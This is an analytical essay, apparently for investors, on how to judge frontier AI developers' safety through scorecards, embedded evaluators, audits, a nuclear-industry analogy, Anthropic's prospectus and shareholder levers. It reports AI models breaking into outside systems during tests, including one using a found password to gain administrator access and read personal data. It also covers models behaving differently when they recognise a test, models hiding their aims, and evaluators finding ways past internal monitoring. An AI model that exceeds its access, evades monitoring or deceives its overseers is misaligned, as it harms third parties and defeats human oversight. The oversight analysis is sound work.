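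Stelling and colleagues say they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could get full marks for having thresholds that are far too high. It could also break a commitment without losing marks. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. The institute's reviewers could consider some conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

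SaferAI also found the most room for improvement in governance. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its rivals would score 75 per cent, compared with the median of 20. The researchers suggest that developers can borrow governance from other industries more easily than methods for measuring AI risk. That also makes a high governance score easier to achieve on paper, because a competent lawyer could write most of the missing provisions in a month.

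### How weights and silence change a score

SaferAI gives a quarter of the weight to each of four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall because it is 14 points ahead on governance. If governance counted for less than about 19 per cent, and the other three areas shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead instead. An investor should therefore ignore the order of those two companies and look at the separate scores.

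The institute's index has the same problem in its lower ranks. Two of its six areas, current harms and information sharing, measure little that bears directly on catastrophic risk. Recalculating the ranking from the published letter grades without those two areas leaves the top four companies in the same order, but xAI rises from seventh to fifth and Z.ai falls from fifth to seventh. Letter grades hide fractions of a point, so the order of the weakest companies is approximate with or without those two areas.

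The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. If reviewers typically differed by a full letter about the same company, the average of seven grades would typically be off by about 0.4 points, which is more than the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But harsh reviewers probably mark every company down, so the gaps between companies should be more reliable than this suggests.

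The treatment of missing items can affect a score more than the weights do. Suppose a framework deserves 60 per cent on half the criteria and never mentions the other half. Under SaferAI's rules an unmentioned item scores zero, so the total would be 30 per cent if the criteria had equal weight. A grader who left out the missing items would give 60 per cent. Zero is a fair score for a document meant to hold the company to account, but it is a poor estimate of what the company does.

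Seven of the twelve frameworks, for example, scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. Large listed companies ordinarily have internal auditors, so some of those seven companies probably have them too. But those auditors may never examine dangerous AI models, and an investor can correctly conclude from a zero that the framework does not promise they will.

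A company can describe itself favourably in survey answers. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether companies had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model. OpenAI replied that government institutes and groups including METR had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. A reviewer could check the names against published reports, but would struggle to check how much time or access the testers had.

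SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati AI company, write its framework, and G42 then came third overall and second on governance. The researchers disclose this help twice, and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores so that anyone can check G42's. The most likely explanation may be innocent, since a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will tend to meet them. The result still shows that a company can raise its score by learning what the graders want.

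Scores also go out of date. SaferAI graded the framework Anthropic adopted in May 2025, which the company has since replaced. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents and OpenAI's pauses, and before embedded evaluators arrived at either company.

### Whether the scores predict anything

Within weeks of the July index, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-ranked of the nine companies, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The two were not a random draw from the nine, so their disclosures count less against the index than the 1-in-36 chance of randomly drawing the top two would suggest.

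Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a company that publishes more will tend to score higher. It will also tend to disclose more incidents. Anthropic, for example, found its break-ins only because it searched old records. OpenAI and Anthropic also test some of the most capable hacking models, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. The disclosures therefore don't refute the index.

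They don't support it either. Several of the failures, including Anthropic's January break-in, had already happened when the reviewers were working, but the reviewers couldn't have learned of them from the public record. A fair test would apply the same measure to every company after the scores came out. For example, one outside group could stage the same harmless simulated incident at all nine companies and time the responses. Even then, with so few companies, the correlation between scores and response times would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

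Nobody seems to have run such a test. Until somebody does, it is safest to use a scorecard as an index to the documents. For instance, the institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of executives, and they want OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to override the Safety Advisory Group. An investor can raise both points with the companies without trusting the grades.

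### Why evaluators moved inside

Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of this approach. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which testers cannot examine by questioning a model. Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

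An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access as an employee and keeps it for longer than a single test of one model. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of such evaluators ongoing access so it can check that the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

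Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

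| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk, starting with how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Six people on site, with internal tools and private reports | Its conclusions, without a company veto but with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions |
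| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Results on released models only, subject to redactions |
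| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its researchers use their own analysis tools | Lessons from the work, which mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's four assessors have agreed to examine only models, tests and monitors. None is tasked with tracing a warning from the tester who noticed it to the executive who decided how to respond. Their reports may therefore give investors excellent evidence about OpenAI's models but little about its institutional capacity. Amodei's broader pledge also covered adherence to commitments and the reporting of incidents.

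### Access, money and the right to publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's employees use. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give a complete, unredacted version of its report to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. That may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the committee gets the findings without going through the chief executive.

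The assessors' access to staff is the weak point. Employees are often the only people who know that a manager ignored a result or that a monitor has been off for a week. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

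Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep a true and embarrassing account out of a report when no document supports it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers could at least learn that an unconfirmed claim exists.

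In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot enough that it might not answer its main questions. Apollo could say this publicly because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the limits of its work, a right Apollo treats as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but says they fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

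The evaluators' funding also differs. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Donors fund METR, which by August 2026 had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though developers give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot looks a lot like contract work. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer, but an investor shouldn't count it as an independent check.

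OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible when publishing would reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers. But a report may then describe the company after repairs, so readers need the date of each finding as well as the publication date.

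### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what these arrangements produce, because METR reviewed the company's risk reports first under weaker terms and then under stronger ones. For a review published on 20 October, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

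METR was given much deeper access in October to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published the results on 5 November. Anthropic no longer had a veto, but it used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed in general terms what it had to leave out.

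So deeper access made METR's judgement better informed but harder for readers to check. Readers have to trust METR more, and its willingness to disagree is important because they would learn nothing from its approval if it approved everything.

METR's record is reassuring on this point. In May, METR (2026) said that a section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

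Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

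The criticism of METR's independence is fair as a matter of rules, but METR's published disagreements count against the idea that friendship has kept it from speaking openly. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. A government's bank supervisor can demand documents and order changes, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, yet METR needs Anthropic's permission, premises and equipment to do this work. An early end to METR's access would be a serious warning sign for investors.

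Evaluators can also create risks. METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The same list shows why companies accept these risks. In three weeks at OpenAI, one METR employee and a colleague from another nonprofit found several new ways to get past the company's internal monitoring, and a similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same result.

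Investors will soon learn little just from knowing that a company has an evaluator. Companies that signed a White House accord in 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so careless developers may have them too. Investors will still be able to distinguish companies by the terms on which their evaluators work.

### Audits against a company's own framework

An auditor compares what a company did with a standard. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The usefulness of these audits will depend on the standard that auditors apply.

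Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with rules the company didn't write, but a frontier AI developer writes its own safety framework. If the developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, an auditor can check that it kept the promise by comparing the test dates with the release dates. Judging whether the tests were hard enough, or the framework's threshold low enough, would require expertise in biology more than in accounting.

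Auditing only whether developers comply with their own frameworks would favour vague ones. A developer that promised five tests and ran one of them a week late would fail, while a rival that promised to "consider testing as appropriate" would pass without testing anything. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use similarly vague wording for significant actions such as pausing development, and that every framework scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk the company would accept. California's fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a framework add to the incentive to be vague.

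Anthropic and METR looked at much the same private evidence, but METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold and Anthropic thought they had not. An auditor with a checklist could not have settled the disagreement. The institute's reviewers had already advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with measurable ones.

It may be too early to audit adequacy. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the brief investigation at OpenAI after the July incidents, thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would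 be.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove them wrong. For example, someone with the logs could test the claim "Our models have not tried to disable their monitoring during internal use." This approach could start now because it doesn't need an agreed industry standard. But the company still chooses the claims, so evaluators should say which important ones it declined to make.

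A compliance audit is still worth having, because companies under pressure skip promised steps and an annual audit will catch some of these lapses. For investors, a clean result is evidence only that the company does what it has written down.

### How nuclear operators review one another

In 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island prompted US nuclear operators to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews their plants confidentially. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site, watching people work and asking them questions. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public never sees the rating, but chief executives learn one another's results at a private annual meeting.

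Confidentiality is meant to encourage candour, since a control-room operator is more likely to admit to a shortcut if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The reviewers also run such plants themselves, so they are hard to fool with tidy paperwork.

Operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The insurance covers damage to the operator's own plant and the cost of lost power, but not harm to neighbours, so the premium reflects only part of the danger.

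Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on liability for harm to the public, each nuclear operator buys liability insurance. After a severe accident at any plant in the country, every operator may also have to pay up to roughly $160 million per reactor into a common fund. INPO ratings do not affect that payment, but sharing the cost of accidents gives every operator a financial reason to want honest reviews of the others.

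Still, candour did not always bring change. INPO confidentially criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. Little improved, and in March 1987 the government's regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO's president wrote to the owner that its approach to managing the plant had not really changed. Within months the company's two top executives left. INPO's criticism had been right, but the owner acted only once the plant was closed and earning nothing.

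### Candour against disclosure

AI developers could copy the visits more easily than the pressure behind them. Nuclear plants mostly serve different regions, so they can share methods without losing customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see what Anthropic removed from METR's report to keep it from competitors. Nonprofit evaluators are therefore a more realistic choice than rivals' staff. Frontier developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's common fund, under which each operator would help pay for a catastrophe at another's plant.

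METR has tried combining private and public reporting. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and private information about how they monitored those models. METR gave each company a private report, then wrote a public report on the whole group, with each company approving what confidential material METR could disclose. This meant companies could be frank in private while the public still learned something, but the public report may describe weaknesses across the industry without identifying those of a particular company.

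Whether to favour candour or disclosure depends on the material. Names, raw interviews and details of open weaknesses usually belong in the private version, because publishing them would silence staff or help attackers. The main conclusions, the limits on access and the extent of the redactions belong in the public version. Publishing these gives staff little reason to stop talking and reveals no trade secrets, so a company's refusal would be hard to justify.

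INPO could keep its ratings private and still put pressure on nuclear operators because a regulator could close a plant and an insurer could charge it more. No US agency has comparable day-to-day power over a frontier developer, and no insurer is known to use an evaluator's rating to price catastrophic AI risk. Publicity currently supplies much of the pressure that the regulator supplied at Peach Bottom, so keeping ratings confidential would reduce the pressure on an AI company more than it did on a nuclear operator.

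## What investors can see and what they can do

AI developers face less pressure from regulators and insurers than nuclear operators do. But AI developers need money, so investors might supply some of the missing pressure. To do that, an investor needs enough information to spot a problem and a way to make the company respond, and few investors have both.

### Access by kind of investor

Anyone can read a listed company's prospectus, the document that describes it to potential shareholders. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) expected trading to begin on 19 November, which gave the public 24 days to read the prospectus before then. Anthropic's website for the offering also had a founders' letter and an eleven-chapter video with a chapter on frontier and safety research.

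A listed US company files an annual report, shorter reports during the year and prompt notices of certain major events. Before each annual meeting it must also describe how its board oversees risk. These filings focus on what matters financially to shareholders, so they can omit events that matter a great deal for safety. For example, a company must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and data. Claude's break-ins harmed other organisations and cost Anthropic little, so Anthropic would probably not have had to announce them even if it had been listed at the time.

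Large private investors can negotiate for more. A typical agreement gives them regular accounts, the annual budget and a right to question managers. Some also get a board seat or a non-voting board observer. Investors could use the same kind of agreement to ask for drill results or internal risk reports. These contractual rights usually end when the company goes public, and a large investment doesn't guarantee them. Court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google, which had put billions of dollars into Anthropic, had no vote, board seat or board observer.

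Pension trustees invest through a fund manager, which tells them what it holds, how the investments performed and how it voted. The trustees can ask what the manager has discussed with an AI company, but the manager may have read only the public documents.

| Investor | What they normally receive | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of public shares | Prospectus, regular filings and published safety documents | How drills went, and which warnings delayed a launch |
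| Large private investor | Whatever it negotiated before paying | Anything it did not think to ask for |
| Fund manager | Public documents and meetings with executives | Much the same as the public |
| Pension trustee | The manager's report on holdings, returns and votes | What the manager asked the company in private |

Disclosure and trading rules limit the advantage fund managers get from meeting executives. US rules generally bar a listed company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential. A manager who learned in a meeting that a safety drill had gone badly might be unable to trade the shares, so some managers may prefer not to hear about it.

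### The right to inspect records

Delaware law also lets any shareholder, however small their stake, inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. A shareholder who wants to investigate misconduct needs a credible reason to suspect it but does not have to prove it.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right to a fixed list of records, including the charter, recent annual accounts, minutes of board and committee meetings, and papers given to directors in connection with actions they took. To get other records, such as emails between managers, a shareholder now has to show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential.

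This limit matters to an investor interested in safety because a warning that never reaches the board may not appear in the records that shareholders can easily see. At the imaginary company whose committee read in April about a dangerous model released in March, a shareholder could get the April minutes. The committee's papers might be harder to get, because the company could argue that the committee only noted the test result and took no action. The messages that safety staff sent to the launch managers before the release would be harder still to get, and only they would show who knew about the danger in time to stop it.

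In Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, shareholders can demand company records only if they have held shares for six months or own at least 5 per cent of the company's shares. Since May 2025, the records they can demand have excluded emails, text messages and social media posts, unless these carry out a corporate action. A listed company can also refuse a demand connected with a pending lawsuit between it and the shareholder, so shareholders have reason to ask for records before they sue.

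### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's October filing is about 69,800 words long, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Meta's was 15,600 words when the company went public. Anthropic's runs to 93 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), and US rules require a short summary when the section is longer than 15 pages.

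In its SEC filing, Anthropic warns that sufficiently advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It attributes this concern to people inside the company and to outside researchers and policymakers. Anthropic also admits in the filing, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

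The passages on misaligned models are more useful for judging institutional capacity because they concern the company's ability to notice problems. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. According to the passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a misaligned model could therefore undermine that research or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. Anthropic adds that models have become better at hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor could reasonably ask what the company is doing differently given that its measurements may become less reliable.

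Anthropic also disclosed that four models had got into real organisations' systems during tests. Mills reports that one used a password it found to become an administrator, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. In September it had concluded that the models were reckless. Investors need both statements because a model can do serious damage while pursuing only its assigned task.

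Anthropic is less definite about the cost of safety. It says its success depends on having the best models, and admits that models may improve faster than it can develop and check safety measures for them. It does not say how much revenue it would give up to close that gap. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and notes that Anthropic presents a slowdown as something the whole industry must do together.

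Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could drive away other customers. The refusal is good evidence that the company will sometimes lose business over a principle. It is weaker evidence that the company would delay a dangerous model, because it did not require anyone to detect a hidden risk or act before a launch date.

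### What the filing leaves out

US disclosure rules do not require a company to publish how many safety staff left last year, how long its last drill took or how often a test result delayed a launch. Neither Mills nor Ortutay reports any such figure from Anthropic's risk section. A prospectus has to describe the workforce where that is material, but a total headcount would not show how many people were on the team testing for biological weapons.

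The warning about existential risk also gives no probability. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. The State of AI quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, as saying the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An investor who reads only that advanced AI "could" pose existential risks will probably imagine a much lower risk than these public statements imply.

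Lawyers have good reason to prefer vague risk disclosures. Officers and directors sign the registration statement, and people who buy the shares can sue if it contains an important falsehood or omission. The company can be liable even if the mistake was honest. This should make the filing more reliable than a speech, but it also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable danger, because shareholders who were warned of a risk will find it harder to claim later that they were misled.

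Courts have been less forgiving when a company describes something that has already happened as merely possible. In the filing, Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" mean that this has already happened. Investors should look for this change of tense in any AI company's risk section, because it separates events from possibilities and gives them something specific to ask about.

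The length of a risk section is a poor guide to its candour. Ortutay reports that SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250 pages. That is at most 15 per cent of the document, compared with 28 per cent for Anthropic's. But SpaceX also has to explain rockets and satellites, and a short section could describe an incident precisely while a long one repeats general warnings. The difference shows that Anthropic's lawyers wrote more, and perhaps that they were more worried about AI.

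OpenAI has no public prospectus for comparison. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that OpenAI said in June it had submitted one confidentially, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that by late October observers expected the company to list in 2027. Until then, OpenAI's investors depend on what they negotiated, and the public depends on what OpenAI chooses or is legally required to publish. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this is not very much.

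### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but not the harm the company's products could do to other people. It mentions job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe only as possible expenses for Anthropic. It also lists the company's public statements about danger as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation".

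Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with Oxfam. Its examples include people whom algorithms wrongly flagged for fraud and a doctor whose skills declined through relying on AI. By his reading, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" that identifies the people supervising the AI and explains whether they could overrule it in practice.

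The strategist Brian Mulberry told Ortutay that a prospectus exists to tell investors what could happen to their money, and he praised US markets for forcing companies to spell out those risks. If a prospectus had to cover every harm to every person, investors would struggle to find the risks to the shares, and courts would struggle to decide which omissions mattered.

Chakravorti has identified a real gap, but the prospectus is the wrong place to fill it. Delaware already requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort more than results. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. For now,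 the company's risk reports contain more about harm to the public than either the prospectus or the benefit report, so investors should read them alongside the prospectus.

### Refusing money, paying less and setting conditions

Investors have the most power before they pay. A developer that needs $10 billion to train its next model has to listen to the few institutions that can supply it. If one of them refuses to invest because the company has never run a drill, the company may run one because that costs less than finding another investor.

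Anthropic has little need for outside money now. In its offering it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including a small number on behalf of existing owners, alongside a private sale worth $26 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, and Mowshowitz put its cash before the offering at about $131 billion. About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from 30 September. A pension fund that declined to buy in November therefore put almost no pressure on the company, whatever its reasons. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over a longer period, so it may need outside money again, and investors will have more influence if it does.

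Selling existing shares is weaker still, because the shares only change hands and the company loses no money. Sellers can hurt a company only by pushing its share price down enough to make raising money more expensive. The finance researchers Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that funds avoiding companies on environmental and social grounds had changed those companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

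A lower share price would work without a boycott if enough investors thought weak risk management made the shares worth less, but there is little sign that they do. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI cut its score for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's value rose by more than $900 billion. In February 2026, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, the same month it loosened its commitment to pause. Its revenue was growing more than twelvefold in a year, so investors may not have been rewarding the weaker commitment, but the low scores did not stop them from paying more.

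Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because a public benefit corporation has duties beyond profit. The shares closed their first Friday at $88.91, above the offer price. Two days of trading are weak evidence, but a large discount would have been a bad sign, since it would have meant that investors valued the shares less because of the company's stated purpose.

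Investors can use contract conditions to seek specific changes in governance. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors wanted a more conventional company to invest in, and OpenAI restructured in October. SoftBank was not the only reason, but the case shows that investors can make funding depend on a change in governance.

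Some of Anthropic's investors have tied money to milestones. The chipmaker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. An investor could set a safety condition in the same way, such as releasing half the money only after an outside evaluator had watched an unannounced drill. But the investors best placed to insist on this may not want to. Zinner found that five of the seven companies that bought shares in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so a long pause in training could cost them sales as well as share value.

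A board observer cannot vote but can still influence executives, because they know that someone outside management is listening. Microsoft took an observer's seat at OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, when competition regulators were examining the relationship. Regulators may therefore object to a large technology company having the access that would make it a better-informed investor. A pension fund or an insurer would raise fewer concerns about competition, but it would need an observer who understood the technical papers.

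### Meetings, votes and resolutions

Once a company is publicly listed, investors rely mostly on persuasion. A large fund manager can ask to meet the chair of the safety committee and usually gets some kind of answer. The company listens partly because the manager could later vote against a director.

In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, made it riskier for large shareholders to threaten to vote against directors. They said that a shareholder with more than 5 per cent of a company's voting shares might have to file much fuller disclosures if it pressed managers for changes, for instance by making its vote for a director depend on them. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest index fund managers, then briefly paused their meetings with companies. They can still ask questions, but they have to be careful about saying what they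 will do if they dislike the answers.

Shareholders can also put a resolution to a vote at the annual meeting. Most resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore one even if a majority votes for it, but few boards like to do so. Resolutions on AI have won sizeable minorities of the vote.

| Company and date | What the resolution requested | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
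| Amazon, May 2024 | A new board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data for AI | About 36% |

Apple's shareholders rejected a similar resolution about AI data in February 2025. None of these resolutions asked about weapons or loss of control. The two most popular asked companies to explain what they were already doing, while the one asking Amazon to set up a committee got the least support. A request for the number of drills held in the past year would be more like the popular ones, because it asks for disclosure and leaves managers to run the company.

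Meta's result looks weak mainly because Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 60 per cent of the votes. Even if every other shareholder had backed the resolution, it would have received only about 40 per cent, so support of 17 per cent means that more than four in ten of the other votes were in favour. At any company with a controlling founder, investors can better judge a resolution's support by excluding the founder's votes.

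The same arithmetic will apply at Anthropic, where Class A shares carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote and the founders own some of those shares. If holders of 60 per cent of the Class A votes supported a resolution and the founders' special share opposed it, the official result would be about 30 per cent in favour. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company's stock but could not vote on the resolution, because all of their stock is non-voting.

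New shareholders will also have to wait before they can propose a resolution. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, an investor must have held $25,000 of shares for at least one year, or a smaller amount for longer. Somebody who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading could not qualify before November 2027. The SEC put changes to the rule on its agenda in 2025, so anyone planning a resolution will need to check the current thresholds.

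Companies also gained more freedom to exclude shareholder resolutions in the season that ended in September 2026. SEC staff used to tell a company whether they agreed that it could exclude a resolution. In November 2025 they said they would stop doing this for most requests that season. A company could decide for itself, and a shareholder who disagreed had to complain publicly or go to court. Texas law also lets some listed companies require anyone proposing a resolution to hold at least $1 million of shares or 3 per cent of the votes.

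Even a resolution that gets a vote may get little support from index funds. Vanguard's funds backed none of about 400 environmental and social resolutions at US companies in the 2024 proxy season. The firm considered many of them too prescriptive or unrelated to financial returns. The financial argument for a resolution on catastrophic risk would be stronger than for most of these, but its supporters would have to make it explicitly.

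### Lawsuits and the effect of founder control

Shareholders can sue over misleading statements as well as over breaches of directors' duty of oversight. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and a leak then reveals that it skipped the tests twice. If the share price falls, investors can sue for their losses without proving that anyone was hurt. This makes false safety claims expensive for a listed company. But a developer that promises nothing specific is harder to sue, which gives companies a reason to be vague, as compliance audits do.

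Holders of $2 million worth of Anthropic's shares can also sue to enforce its duty to balance profit against the public benefit. At $88.91 a share, that is about 22,500 shares, which many pension schemes but few individuals could afford. Judges are likely to give the directors wide discretion in balancing the two, so suing would probably help only if the directors had ignored the public interest altogether.

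Founder control removes some of these levers and weakens others.

| Lever | Main weakness at Anthropic | Effect of founder control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to invest | The company has plenty of cash | None |
| Paying a lower price | Other investors set the price | Weakens it, because no bidder can take over a cheap company without the founders |
| Contract conditions | The company must want the money | None |
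| Board observer | The company must agree | None |
| Private meetings | Managers can ignore advice | Weakens them, because investors cannot threaten to outvote the founders |
| Electing directors | The trust chooses four of the seven | Removes it |
| Resolutions | Usually advisory | Removes the chance of winning, but not the publicity |
| Lawsuits | They usually follow the damage | None |

Investors can use their remaining powers mostly before they invest or after a disaster. In between, when a board might be deciding whether to release a model, ordinary shareholders at Anthropic can do little except ask questions in public.

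### Whether investors want what the public needs

More power for investors would make the public safer only if investors wanted the company to be careful, and there are strong reasons to doubt that they do. Like bank shareholders before 2008, they can lose no more than their stake, while a catastrophe could kill people who own no shares. The company could pay compensation only until its assets ran out. Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Most victims of a large enough disaster would therefore go uncompensated.

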